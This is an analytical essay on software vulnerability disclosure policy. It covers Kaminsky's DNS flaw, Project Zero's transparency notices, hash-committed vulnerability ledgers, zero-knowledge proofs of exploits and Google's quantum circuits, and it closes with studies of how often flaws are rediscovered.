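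The five finders or groups of finders revealed different things. Clickjacking had a descriptive name but no patch, while the Linux patches for Spectre and Meltdown were public for more than two months before the companies published the flaws. The certificate team revealed the least, promising something important without describing the weak component or the method, and it asked people to wait only a few weeks.

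### Whom did the secrecy serve?

Critics said that partial disclosure mainly serves the finder. Kaminsky admitted that he did not want anyone to steal his thunder at the Las Vegas conference, and SensePost's *What? no comment on the DNS thing ??* says his promise to reveal everything there looked like an obvious way to fill the room. At the conference, other researchers gave him a mock award for the most overhyped bug. Edge argues that finders should either publish everything or say nothing, because a partial announcement informs attackers but not everyone else. He adds that developers of smaller DNS programs, who had no advance notice, could not check whether their own code was vulnerable. A reader replied to the article that those developers had learned enough from the patch to protect themselves against the whole class of attack, even without knowing the specific trick.

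Others accepted the secrecy but objected to the ban on guessing. Bejtlich (2008), in *Re*, a reply on the same mailing list as Flake's post, compared the ban to Barbra Streisand's lawsuit over a photograph of her house, which drew far more attention to the photograph. He wrote that people who advise management cannot just tell executives to trust Dan. Flake supposed that an average security specialist who knows little about DNS would need N days to work out the flaw, and that a bright criminal with money at stake would need N/4. Thirty days of silence would then protect people only if N were more than 120. He argued that as long as everyone keeps quiet, nobody learns what N is, and administrators may think they have a month when they have a day.

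Flake's own post supports his argument about timing, since someone with his talent needed 13 days or less to work out the flaw. But a leak followed his guess, and two days later exploits were public that many criminals could use, though they could not have worked out the flaw themselves. Vixie had warned in *Not a Guessing Game* that anyone who guessed correctly would take control of the schedule.

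The cryptographer Bruce Schneier defended Kaminsky on other grounds. In *Lesson From the DNS Bug* (Schneier, 2008), he argued that Kaminsky had found the flaw by accident and that it would be ridiculous to think nobody else ever would. He also said that a leak was inevitable with so many people informed, and that the details had "undoubtedly" reached criminals before 21 July. He later added a note to the copy of the essay on his blog, *The DNS Vulnerability* (Schneier, 2008), saying that someone else had discovered the vulnerability first.

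This is a good argument for telling the vendors, since a flaw that others will find has to be fixed. It is a weaker defence of announcing the flaw while most servers were unpatched, because even if others would have found it eventually, the details might not have come out within two weeks. Schneier also offers no evidence that criminals had the details early. Faber looked through underground chat channels and found a reaction to the 8 July news ("haha nice") and, from 21 July on, links to the leaked explanation. A careful criminal could have had the details and told nobody, but Faber's findings don't support the claim that criminals "undoubtedly" had them early.

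By October Kaminsky was himself complaining about partial disclosure. In *This Was Not What I Had In Mind* (Kaminsky, 2008), he said that the press now treated every withheld detail as a sign that the internet was about to collapse, and that this would encourage dishonest firms to invent flaws and sell protection against them. He thought partial disclosure made sense only as a "call to arms", when users can act on the flaw. Users could install a patch on 8 July, but Sockstress had no patch, and vendors could not be relied on to produce one before somebody worked out the attack. He said he would never again decide on such an announcement alone, and proposed a council of experts who would examine a finder's claim under a confidentiality agreement. Commenters doubted that this would work. One noted that publicity before a talk benefits the finder, the conference and the companies selling defences,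 so nobody in the business had much reason to submit to a council.

### Do these secrets usually fail?

The four cases in the table in which outsiders worked out all or part of a secret are remembered largely for that reason. When a researcher hints at a flaw and explains it two months later as planned, the press has nothing to report in between. Suppose, with invented figures, that researchers make 100 such announcements and outsiders work out 10 of the secrets early. If the press writes about all 10 failures but only 5 of the 90 successes, a reader of old articles will find 10 failures in 15 cases and conclude that two thirds of such secrets fail, when the true figure is 10%. To measure the rate, someone would have to list the announcements on the day they were made, for instance from conference programmes, and follow every one.

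The famous cases are also unusual. Kaminsky's claim reached the BBC and *The New York Times*, which must have drawn far more people to the problem than a typical hint would. The answer that emerged after 13 days also wasn't all guesswork, because Matasano supplied the missing step from a private briefing. Without Matasano, Flake or one of his readers might have added it the next day or a month later. But 13 days is only the time until someone spoke in public. Anyone who worked out the flaw sooner had a reason to stay silent if they accepted Kaminsky's request or wanted to use the flaw.

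The DNS case allows one comparison that does not depend on which stories people remember. The details of the flaw stayed secret for 99 days while dozens of organisations prepared the fix, but for only 13 days after the public learned that the flaw existed. The difference is large enough to suggest that publicity sped up the search considerably. However, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the announcement from that of the patch and Kaminsky's remarks about ports and transaction IDs, which came out the same day.

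## Does a notice that names only the product help attackers?

Kaminsky's audience knew what his secret was about, how serious it was and what the patch changed. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches widely used products for vulnerabilities, reveals far less when it announces a flaw. Since July 2025, under a practice it calls Reporting Transparency, it has listed each flaw publicly within about a week of reporting it, although a Google spokesperson told iTnews that one week is not a strict limit (*Google's Project Zero to make faster vulnerability announcements*). Each entry names the vendor or open-source project that received the report, the affected product, the report date and the date the 90-day deadline expires. Project Zero withholds the type of flaw, its severity, the technical details and any proof of concept.

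### A warning for the firms downstream

Many products contain parts that another company made. For example, a phone maker builds a chip maker's graphics driver into its phones, so the phone's owner depends on both companies. Tim Willis of Project Zero, who announced the policy, calls the delay between the first company's fix and its arrival in the second company's product the "upstream patch gap". A phone maker that sees a notice about the driver can ask the chip maker when the fix will come and set aside engineers to test it.

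Project Zero could instead warn phone makers privately, but by default it doesn't. In its experience, sharing reports under embargo leads to more leaks, slower patches and inconsistent choices about whom to include (Project Zero 2019, updated for the new policy). A public notice reaches every affected firm at once, but it also reaches attackers.

The 2025 and 2026 lists contain 146 different reports. Project Zero last updated the 2025 list in March 2026, and its 2026 list runs to 3 November.

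| | 2025 list | 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 39 | 107 |
| Closed, with a fix time | 37 | 57 |
| Median fix time | 75 days | 42 days |
| Shortest and longest fix time | 1 and 201 days | 0 and 101 days |
| Open, deadline not yet reached | 0 | 44 |
| Past the deadline without a fix | 1 | 6 |
| Closed without a fix time | 1 | 0 |

The drop in the median from 75 days in 2025 to 42 in 2026 may overstate the policy's effect, because the slowest fixes of 2026 are not in the figure yet. By 3 November, vendors had held 46 of the 2026 reports for at least 90 days. If the six flaws in this group that are still unfixed are counted as the slowest, the group's median is about 70 days, close to the 2025 figure. The mix of vendors also changed between the two years.

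The lists contain even less information about the upstream patch gap. Project Zero records the first date it knows a user's device had the fix, but the entry is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 closed reports in 2026. For the other 11, the date is the same as that of the fix, and the products are ones such as Windows and VirtualBox, which their makers deliver directly to users. For one Samsung flaw from 2025, the first phone known to have the fix got it three weeks after Samsung fixed the flaw on 7 October.

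### What an attacker learns from a name

Project Zero argues that all sufficiently complex software contains vulnerabilities, so telling people that there is one in Android's media server, for example, does not materially help an attacker. Willis said the notices would not help attackers and called them "an alert, not a blueprint". This is persuasive for a product like Windows, which has tens of millions of lines of code, because an attacker has nearly as much work to do after the notice as before.

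Other entries on the list are more specific. Cisco's openh264 and Ittiam's libhevc are libraries that each process one video format, so naming them narrows the search to a much smaller body of code. The list has no column for severity, but Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero only reports vulnerabilities with substantial severity and a demonstrated effect on security. An attacker who reads a notice therefore knows that experts have found a serious vulnerability in that product.

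An attacker can learn more from many notices about the same product than from one. On 25 August 2026 alone, Project Zero reported 14 flaws in Apple's code for reading picture files, which it lists as "Image Codecs". By 3 November, 25 reports about that code were open. Without finding any of the reported flaws, an attacker can infer from the number of reports that the code probably has others. In Bostrom's terms, this is an attention hazard. The hazard may be small, because attackers have favoured picture-reading code for years and the most capable ones probably needed no reminder.

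In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Bruce Schneier (2025) liked that the policy pressures vendors to patch quickly, but worried that notices without a severity rating could cause needless panic. Adding a rating would calm some users and alarm others, and it would help attackers choose among the products. Schneier was also concerned that Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. Apple's products do account for 44 of the 146 reports, twice as many as Google's, but Google's account for six of the seven flaws that were past their deadline without a fix.

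Willis promised to monitor the trial's effects and share the findings. More than 15 months later, Project Zero replaced its disclosure deadlines and kept the notices, but Silvanovich's announcement of the new policy contains no findings about them. No one appears to have published an assessment of whether the notices help attackers. Project Zero could run a fairly simple experiment by publishing notices for a random half of its reports and comparing how often someone else reports the same flaw before the deadline with and without a notice. This would miss attackers who keep their finds to themselves, but it would show whether the notices speed up rediscovery among people who report the flaws they find.

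### Ten commits or three thousand

Project Zero's argument is weakest for small open-source projects. Their developers usually work in public, so anyone can read a change to the source code as soon as they publish it, but the release that brings it to users may follow weeks later. Project Zero itself considers a public source patch usually equivalent to disclosing the flaw, even if the developers don't mark it as a security fix. Attackers still have to recognise the patch among the other changes, and they can learn from a notice which project to watch and from what date.

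Suppose an attacker needs an hour to decide whether a commit fixes a security flaw. If a small library has ten relevant commits in the 90 days after a report, he can read them all in ten hours, and on average he will reach the fix after five or six. If a large project has 3,000 relevant commits in the same period, reading them all takes 3,000 hours, or 75 working weeks. He could first discard commits that only change documentation or tests, but he would still have far more to read than in the small library.

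A notice also changes an attacker's expectations much more for the small library than for the large project. If the library's developers quietly repair a serious flaw about once a year, a random 90-day period has about a 22% chance of containing such a repair. After a notice, the chance is close to 100%, provided the developers fix the flaw before the deadline. The large project might repair 30 serious flaws in the same period anyway, so one more makes little difference.

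A notice saves an attacker the most time if he doesn't care which library he breaks. With 500 small libraries to choose from, he would have to read 5,000 commits every 90 days to catch the hidden fixes, but a notice that names one library reduces that to ten.

These figures are for a person reading the commits. According to Silvanovich, AI models now work out flaws from patches so quickly that assuming no delay between patch and exploit is "a reasonable, though imperfect" model of attackers. At a hypothetical ten cents a commit, a model could screen the large project's 3,000 commits for $300 and the 500 small libraries for $500. A serious attacker could afford both without waiting for a notice. Cheap screening makes public commits more dangerous, but it also reduces the extra harm a notice does by pointing to them.

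FreeType, an open-source library that draws text on many phones and computers, shows how a notice can help people and also put them at risk. Its developers received four reports from Project Zero in late April 2026 and fixed each flaw within four days. A notice can take about a week to appear, so the fixes may already have been public when the notices came out. Project Zero does not know when any of the four fixes first reached a user's device. A phone maker could learn from the notices that it should take the newest version of FreeType, while an attacker could learn that one of a few recent commits repairs a flaw that the phones still have. Developers can guard against this by preparing a fix privately and publishing it with the release, but companies that build on their code will still need time to pass it on.

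In March 2025 a blogger advised people to stop running atop, a small open-source program that monitors Linux computers, and at first gave no reason. In an online discussion called *Problems with the heap*, the makers of Bismuth, a tool that scans code for bugs, then claimed that it had found the flaw. They kept the details private until atop's maintainer was ready, so nobody else could check the claim at the time. The discussion's title gave a further clue, since the heap is memory that a program sets aside while it runs. The case suggests that a flaw in a small program can be found quickly, but not that the program's name alone is enough to find it.

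### OpenSSL, curl and Drupal

Software projects also give notice of their own fixes. Three of these notices, for OpenSSL, curl and Drupal, attracted enough attention to serve as rough tests of whether people can find a flaw from a product name and a date. OpenSSL is a library that encrypts a large share of internet traffic, curl is a tool and library for transferring data, and Drupal is a system for running websites.

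| Notice | What the developers announced | Time before the fix | Did anyone find the flaw from the notice? | After the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drupal, 21 March 2018 | A "highly critical" flaw in several versions, with a fix on 28 March | 7 days | Nobody is known to have done so | First public exploit after 15 days, with attacks soon afterwards |
| OpenSSL, 25 October 2022 | A critical flaw in version 3.0, with a fix on 1 November | 7 days | Nobody is known to have done so | Code that crashed vulnerable programs within days, but no known wave of attacks |
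| curl, early October 2023 | One flaw of high and one of low severity, with fixes on 11 October | About a week | Nobody is known to have done so | Demonstrations of a crash soon after, but no known wave of attacks |

All three notices revealed more than Project Zero's do, because they included a severity rating. OpenSSL's developers also said that versions before 3.0 were safe, so the flaw had to be in code they had added or changed for version 3.0, released about a year earlier. That was a useful clue, but version 3.0 was a major revision, so there was still a great deal of code to search.

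Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, refused to say which versions of curl had a serious flaw, because the range would have let others identify the problem area very accurately. The flaw had entered with version 7.69.0 in March 2020, in code that connects through a SOCKS5 proxy, a type of intermediary server. If he had named that version, people could have limited their search to the changes in that release.

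The OpenSSL notice also supports Schneier's concern about panic. Administrators around the world spent a week preparing for a critical flaw, and the developers of Fedora, a version of Linux, postponed a release to wait for the fix. By 1 November, OpenSSL's developers had lowered the rating from critical to high because further analysis suggested that attackers would rarely be able to run their own code through the flaw. The preparation was still useful because users had to update, but many had put off other work for a danger smaller than announced.

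Drupal's developers had warned that exploits might appear within hours or days of the release. The first public exploit appeared 15 days after the release, on 12 April. Someone published it the same day that the security company Check Point published a detailed explanation of the flaw, and attacks followed quickly. If outsiders needed two weeks to produce an exploit with the patch available, it is not surprising that none of them published the flaw in the week before the release, when they knew only the product's name and the flaw's severity. But attackers may have had private exploits earlier. Later that month Drupal's developers gave two days' notice of a fix for a related flaw. Attackers had the first exploit to work from by then, and they were exploiting the new flaw within hours of the fix's release.

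The three cases suggest that a week's notice from a vendor that has a fix ready is fairly safe. Even Kaminsky's secret, which became public after 13 days, would have lasted that long. The three cases are much weaker evidence about Project Zero's notices, which come at the start of the repair and can precede the details by 90 days, because together they cover only about 21 days. If people found a flaw at an average rate of once a month after a notice, there would still be about a 50% chance (e^−0.7) of no discovery during any of the three weeks, but a 95% chance of at least one within 90 days. With the 30-day deadline that Project Zero plans to introduce in January 2028, that chance would be 63%.

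## Can someone prove they hold a flaw without revealing it?

A finder who gives no details may not be believed, but anyone who hears the details can leak them. Kaminsky had to explain the DNS flaw privately to Thomas Ptacek to convince him it was new, and Ptacek's firm later published the explanation by mistake.

A hash commitment lets a finder prove that she had written a particular text by a certain date. A zero-knowledge proof lets her show that her exploit works without revealing it.

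### Sealing a report with a hash

A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length. Anyone who has the file can compute the string quickly, but with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to make two files with the same string. Researchers found a practical way to make two files with the same MD5 string, which is how Sotirov's team forged its certificate in 2008. Nobody has yet found a practical way to do either with newer functions such as SHA-256 and SHA-3.

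The Porter researcher could have sealed her report like this:

1. She writes the full report on the flaw.
2. She adds a long random number to the file.
3. She computes the file's hash and posts it on 6 March, somewhere that others can see the date.
4. In June she publishes the file, including the random number. Anyone can hash it and compare the result with her post.

The random number protects her if someone can guess the rest of the file. Suppose the file contained only the sentence "Porter does not check file names in its archive unpacker." An attacker could write a similar sentence for each combination of Porter's 40 components and 50 common kinds of mistake, and hash all 2,000 in well under a second. He could try thousands of other wordings just as easily, and a match would reveal where the flaw is. If the file also contained a 256-bit random number, he would have to guess that too,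 and it has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

The commitment proves that the text existed on 6 March, but not that the flaw is real. The researcher might have sealed a mistaken report. She might also have sealed a hundred contradictory ones, planning to open only the one that turned out to be right.

### Anthropic's ledger

The AI company Anthropic (2026) uses its Claude models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities, including an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced without a general release. It publishes a ledger of SHA-3-512 hashes, one for each finding that it has reported or plans to report. These were the counts on 2 November 2026:

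| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Hashes in the ledger | 7,349 |
| Reported to the developers of 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |
| Named in the public advisories that Anthropic lists | 98 |

At first an entry shows only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity once it has reported the finding, and names the project and the type of flaw when the disclosure window closes. Project Zero's notices name the product but withhold the severity. An attacker learns almost nothing from a sealed entry marked "high", since the flaw could be in any of hundreds of projects. An attacker can learn more from the totals, which suggest that anyone with a similar model could find many flaws in this kind of software.

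According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hash covers fields including the project, the flaw's type and location, the description, the steps to reproduce it and a fingerprint of the proof of concept. The listed fields don't include a random value. This probably matters little for a long report, because an attacker would have to guess every word of the description exactly. But Anthropic leaves a field empty if it doesn't have the information yet, and a sparse entry would be easier to guess. Adding a random value would make guessing harder and take almost no effort.

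Readers also have to take the dates partly on trust. The "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash, so an outsider who wants independent proof needs a saved copy of the ledger from that time. But Anthropic never removes a hash, even when it withdraws the finding, so readers could notice if it published hashes for many reports and revealed only the good ones.

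People have to check whether the findings are real. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2%. But Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly to developers without this review, and it warns that those reports may contain false positives. The number of findings it had reported fell between October and November because it discovered that many were duplicates.

In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, a critique for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity examined the ledger nearly three weeks after its launch. It showed the same 27 fixed findings as on the first day, and ten others had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without being published. It also omitted the measurements behind its severity ratings and CVE-2026-4747, the only flaw with a CVE number in Anthropic's original announcement. Some patches were older than Anthropic's reports,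 so others may have found those flaws first. By November Anthropic had added the missing flaw and linked its findings to public advisories. The ten late findings illustrate a limit of any commitment. Readers can check a report against its hash once it is published, but the owner can still choose not to publish it.

### Proving that an exploit works

In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A textbook example uses a red pen and a green pen that look the same to a colour-blind man. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. His friend then tells him whether he swapped them. If the pens were identical, she could only guess, with about one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers he is convinced the pens differ, but he still doesn't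 know which one is red.

For a software flaw, the prover's statement is "I know an input that makes this program do something forbidden within a certain number of steps." *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that prepares such statements for proof. The tool translates the program, which both sides have, into instructions for a simple imaginary computer, and then into a huge system of equations. The equations have a solution only if there is a run of the program in which each step follows correctly from the one before and the program breaks a rule, for example by writing outside the memory set aside for it. The prover uses her exploit to produce a solution, then proves to the verifier that she has one without revealing it.

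The team tested the tool on old versions of three programs: GRIT, which converts images for a handheld games console; FFmpeg, which processes video; and OpenSSL, which had Heartbleed, a flaw found in 2014 that let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory.

| Program | Instructions | Steps needed to show the flaw | Time to prove | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | 3,000 | 5,000 | 3 min 40 s | 845 MB |
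| FFmpeg | 24,000 | 79,000 | 1 h 22 min | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL | 340,000 | 1.3 million | 36 h 45 min | 460 GB |

These times are for a machine with 128 processor cores. A day and a half is acceptable for a flaw as serious as Heartbleed, but a web browser is far larger than any of these programs, and some flaws appear only after a program has run for a very long time.

The verifier of the OpenSSL proof learned the program's exact version and that it leaked one user's data to another. The verifier also learned an upper limit on the number of steps and something about the kinds of instructions that carried the data. The proof did not reveal that the leak involved "heartbeat" requests, the short messages that gave the flaw its name, but the verifier still knew the product and the type of flaw, which are the second and third steps of the disclosure ladder. All three flaws were already public, so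 the experiment could not show whether a skilled searcher would have found them from that information.

### Google's secret circuits

In March 2026, researchers at Google Quantum AI and their partners used a zero-knowledge proof to disclose a new attack, apparently for the first time. Bitcoin and Ethereum rely on elliptic-curve cryptography. A coin's owner signs payments with a private key, which ordinary computers cannot work out from the matching public key in any reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could, but nobody has built one yet. How urgently the currencies need new cryptography depends partly on how large that computer would have to be.

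In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimate that a quantum attack on these currencies would need 1,200 logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum memory) and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine the running time. A second version would need 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. The lowest gate count published before was about 200 million, with roughly twice as many qubits.

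The team withheld the circuits (the exact sequences of operations) because it feared attackers could use them. It published how many computing resources the circuits need because people who overestimate this might put off changing their cryptography. But unsupported figures would have been hard to believe, and alarming claims can themselves damage confidence in a currency. The team also contacted the US government, according to Google's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*.

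The proof covers one step, the addition of two points on the curve, which a full attack repeats 28 times. A public checking program takes the secret circuit, counts its qubits and gates, and tests it on 9,024 random inputs. The program derives these inputs from the circuit, which makes it hard for the team to pick easy ones. A circuit that failed on one input in a thousand would have about a 0.01% chance of passing. The team also published a hash of the circuit. It acknowledged that the proof revealed two general features of the design, but considered neither surprising because recent attacks had them too.

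On 17 April the security company Trail of Bits showed that the checking program had errors. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) presented a forged proof of a circuit with no Toffoli gates, which the original checker accepted. Google corrected the program, and the errors did not affect its scientific claims. But people relying on the proof had been trusting Google's programmers as well as its physicists. Trail of Bits argued that zero-knowledge proofs move trust elsewhere instead of removing it, and that they can't replace eventually publishing the details, since defenders use those too.

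### Matched in two months

By 1 June an outsider had matched the secret circuits. The design in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) uses about 1.5% more qubits and somewhat fewer gates than the secret ones. Schrottenloher published the design and code in full so that others could reproduce the result.

| Circuit for one point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
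|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits (withheld) | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Google, fewest gates (withheld) | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

Craig Gidney, one of the Google researchers, congratulated Schrottenloher the same day. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, explained that the main idea was already in print. Four months before the proofs, his team had published a more efficient method of multiplication, the part of point addition that takes the most computation, in a paper on a different algorithm. Schrottenloher had read the team's earlier papers and "put two and two together".

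It is hard to say how much the announcement sped this up. Gidney had made his improvement about a year before, and nobody published a match during the roughly nine months of silence. But outsiders lacked the multiplication method for most of that time. They had it for about four months before the announcement and matched his result two months after it, a much smaller contrast than Kaminsky's 99 days and 13. Others were also already working on the problem. Trail of Bits mentions a paper on saving qubits in the same calculation that came out days after Google's, too soon to have been a response.

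But the announcement clearly gave people a target. Schrottenloher compared his costs with Google's line by line, and Gidney wrote that others were setting up a public contest as a direct result of the paper. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest on point addition in which more than 100 people and their AI agents improved one another's circuits. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-authored both this paper and Google's. By 26 July, the best entry's score (qubits multiplied by gates) was 50% below Google's. The contest's task was somewhat easier, but a version adapted to the full attack needed only 1,162 qubits and 1.7 million gates.

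Work on the problem has continued. *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) reduced the full attack to 835 qubits in July, but with about 24 times as many gates as Google's smaller circuit. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cites another open challenge on the same curve in November.

### Does better proof attract more searchers?

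Gidney writes that he wanted to try the experiment and enjoyed it, but that researchers should publish such results openly from now on. He expects a proof of a withheld result to draw attention, and guesses that it could easily lead to a hundred times as many people working on a quantum computing problem. He also writes that knowing a solution exists is sometimes enough to find it, and that violent or powerful people can learn from a proof whom to coerce into revealing it.

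A bare announcement has all three of these effects if people believe it, so how much a proof adds depends on how much they would otherwise have doubted the claim. If specialists would have given a stranger's claim a 20% chance of being true, a sound proof makes a search about five times as promising. A proof adds little to a claim from Google's team that specialists already believed. Most of the attention in 2026 probably came from the team's reputation and the size of the improvement, and would have come without the proof. An unknown researcher has more to gain from a proof, but her proof would also lead more additional people to search for the flaw.

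Doubt about Kaminsky's claim may have protected his secret for a few days. A public proof on 8 July would have removed that protection, but it would also have helped administrators decide whether to install the patch. A convincing proof therefore helps users only when disbelief is delaying defenders more than attackers.

Cuéllar and colleagues' method lets a finder avoid public attention by running the proof privately with one verifier. The vendor will usually still need the details to write a fix, so a private proof is more useful for people who have to act without knowing how the flaw works, such as a hospital deciding whether to disconnect Porter for two months.

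## How often do people find the same flaw independently?

Schrottenloher matched Google's secret circuits two months after the announcement, but he might have done so anyway. The effect of an announcement depends on how soon other people would have made the discovery without it. If criminals would have found the Porter flaw within a week anyway, the post of 6 March could expose users to attack at most a week earlier, but if criminals would have needed six years, it could expose users years earlier.

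Governments have the same problem with the flaws they keep for spying and police work. The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide which of them to report to the vendor. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to report a flaw if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough.

### Counting second reports

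In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment confirmed that two or three parties had independently found 14 (7.7%) of the 182 vulnerabilities whose finders Microsoft named in its security bulletins between 2002 and 2004. When several people report the same flaw to Microsoft before it has a fix, Microsoft sometimes credits all of them. Ozment read the finders' own reports or wrote to them, to exclude people who had worked together. He was responding to Eric Rescorla, who argued in 2004 that programs contain so many flaws that two people seldom find the same one. If so, publishing a patch would mostly alert attackers to flaws they would never have found.

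For one of the 14 flaws, Microsoft received the two reports nine days apart in March 2003. For another, the second report came more than two years after the first, while the flaw was still unfixed. Ozment could only count second finds made before the fix, and Microsoft usually fixed flaws in less than three months. Half of the 14 went unfixed for about 110 days or longer, which is consistent with flaws being more likely to be found again the longer they stay unfixed. Microsoft may also have left some second finders out of its bulletins, so the true share was probably higher.

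Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) applied the same idea to much larger records in *Taking Stock*. They examined 2,679 vulnerabilities, almost all of high or critical severity, and counted those that a second party had reported before the first report became public.

| Software | Period | Vulnerabilities | With a second finder | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
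| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures correct the paper's first version, which had rates about three points higher for Chrome and Firefox. Some of Chrome's duplicates were repeat reports of the same flaw by ClusterFuzz, Google's own fuzzer (a tool that feeds a program junk data until it crashes). Herr and colleagues checked Chrome's duplicates by hand and kept only those with two different finders. They still count a flaw that both ClusterFuzz and an outsider found, because attackers can run fuzzers too.

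The OpenSSL figure is based on only two cases and incomplete records. For example, a Google engineer and the Finnish company Codenomicon found Heartbleed within days of each other in 2014, after it had been in the code for years, but OpenSSL's list credits only the engineer.

### A company's private stock

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied flaws that the finders had kept to themselves. Their employer, the RAND Corporation, obtained data on more than 200 exploits, dated 2002 to 2016, from a company they call BUSBY that supplies governments. For each exploit, Ablon and Bogart checked whether anyone else had since disclosed the flaw publicly.

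Over the 14 years, others disclosed about 40% of the flaws, but the annual figure of 5.76% became famous. Motherboard based its headline, *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, on the annual figure, and people who favour keeping flaws secret cited it to support their position.

The figure is surprisingly low given the rest of the report. To get it, Ablon and Bogart divided the 14 years into one-year periods, calculated the share of the stock that others had disclosed in each, and took the median. This kind of median shrinks as the periods get shorter, because more of them contain no disclosures. For 90-day periods it was 0.87%, which would add up to only 3.4% over a year, and for 30-day periods it was zero.

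They also ran a survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live, on 127 exploits with good dates. They estimated that it took 6.9 years on average for someone else to disclose the flaw, and that a quarter of the flaws were disclosed within 1.51 years. At a constant rate, the first estimate implies that 13.5% are disclosed each year and the second implies 17%, both more than twice the famous figure.

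Hanno Böck, on his blog hboeck, called the data so weak that the conclusions were almost meaningless. BUSBY, the company that supplied the data, is anonymous and has an interest in the result. It removed 20 to 30 flaws as too sensitive, and nobody outside can check how it chose them. Böck's main objection is that the report does not measure how often a government's rivals hold the same flaws it does, which is what the policy debate is about. BUSBY's rivals did not share their stocks, so Ablon and Bogart compared BUSBY's flaws with public disclosures and assumed that the overlap with rivals' stocks would be similar. They called this assumption weak, but only in the body of the report.

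Other evidence about private stocks is thin. Brown of Exodus, a company that had supplied a Firefox zero-day to a law enforcement customer, told Motherboard that the average shelf life of an exploit was closer to one year, with a maximum of three. At a constant rate, an average of one year would mean losing 63% of a stock annually. Some of that loss may not be due to rediscovery, because developers can also disable an exploit by rewriting the code without noticing the flaw. Herr and colleagues mention a leak of US National Security Agency hacking tools by a group called the Shadow Brokers. Someone else had already discovered one of five serious vulnerabilities in that leak (20%), but with so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%.

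### One yearly scale

The studies cover different periods, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Microsoft's 7.7% is for about three months, while BUSBY's 5.76% is for a full year. The table gives a low and a high estimate of the chance that someone else finds a flaw and reports or discloses it within a year.

| Data | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2002–2004 | 7.7% | 27% |
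| Chrome | 10.2% | 33% |
| Android | 21.9% | 59% |
| BUSBY | 5.8% | 17% |

For Microsoft, Chrome and Android, the low estimate is the share of flaws with a recorded second finder. It assumes that nobody else would have found the remaining flaws if they had stayed open longer. The high estimate assumes that people would have kept rediscovering flaws at the pace of the first three months if the vendor had not fixed them. Within those three months, a second party had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android ones. For BUSBY, the low estimate is the published figure and the high one comes from the survival analysis.

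In both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. The high estimates are about right if rediscoveries then became less frequent only because fixes ended the counting, but too high if the cause was that people had found the easy flaws first. Herr and colleagues left the effect of fix times for later work, but their data on flaws with several extra finders suggest that ease matters. If all Chrome flaws had been equally easy to find and had stayed open equally long, only about 6% of the rediscovered ones would have had two or more extra finders, but about 20% did. For Android, the expected share is 12% and the actual share was around 30%.

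On this scale the studies' results differ much less than their headlines suggest. BUSBY's survival figures of 13.5% to 17% lie inside the range for Chrome, although Herr and colleagues thought the gap between their results and RAND's was striking. BUSBY's average life of 6.9 years corresponds to a rate of 0.012 a month, close to the made-up combined rate of 0.01 at which hostile searchers found the flaw before the post in the Porter example. Chrome's pace in the first three months corresponds to 0.033 a month and Android's to 0.075.

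Even at Android's rediscovery rate, there was about an 80% chance that nobody else would report the same flaw within 90 days. So for most serious flaws of that period, secrecy probably gave users more time, and an announcement could have taken away much of it.

### Why the results differ

The studies defined a match differently. Herr and colleagues counted any two parties who reported the same flaw to the vendor, and bug bounties encourage such reports. Ablon and Bogart counted only public disclosures, so two governments could hold the same exploit for ten years without producing a match. The time available for a match also varied. A person connected with OpenSSL told Herr and colleagues that an open-source project may fix a flaw within seven days, which leaves little chance for a second report.

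The flaws were not equally hard to find, and BUSBY kept only those it could turn into working exploits. According to Ablon and Bogart, private teams may also search differently from people who report flaws publicly, and fuzzing often finds different flaws than reading code does. Exploits that BUSBY had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average, so Ablon and Bogart suggest finding flaws in-house. The short lifespan would also make sense if the sellers had told other customers.

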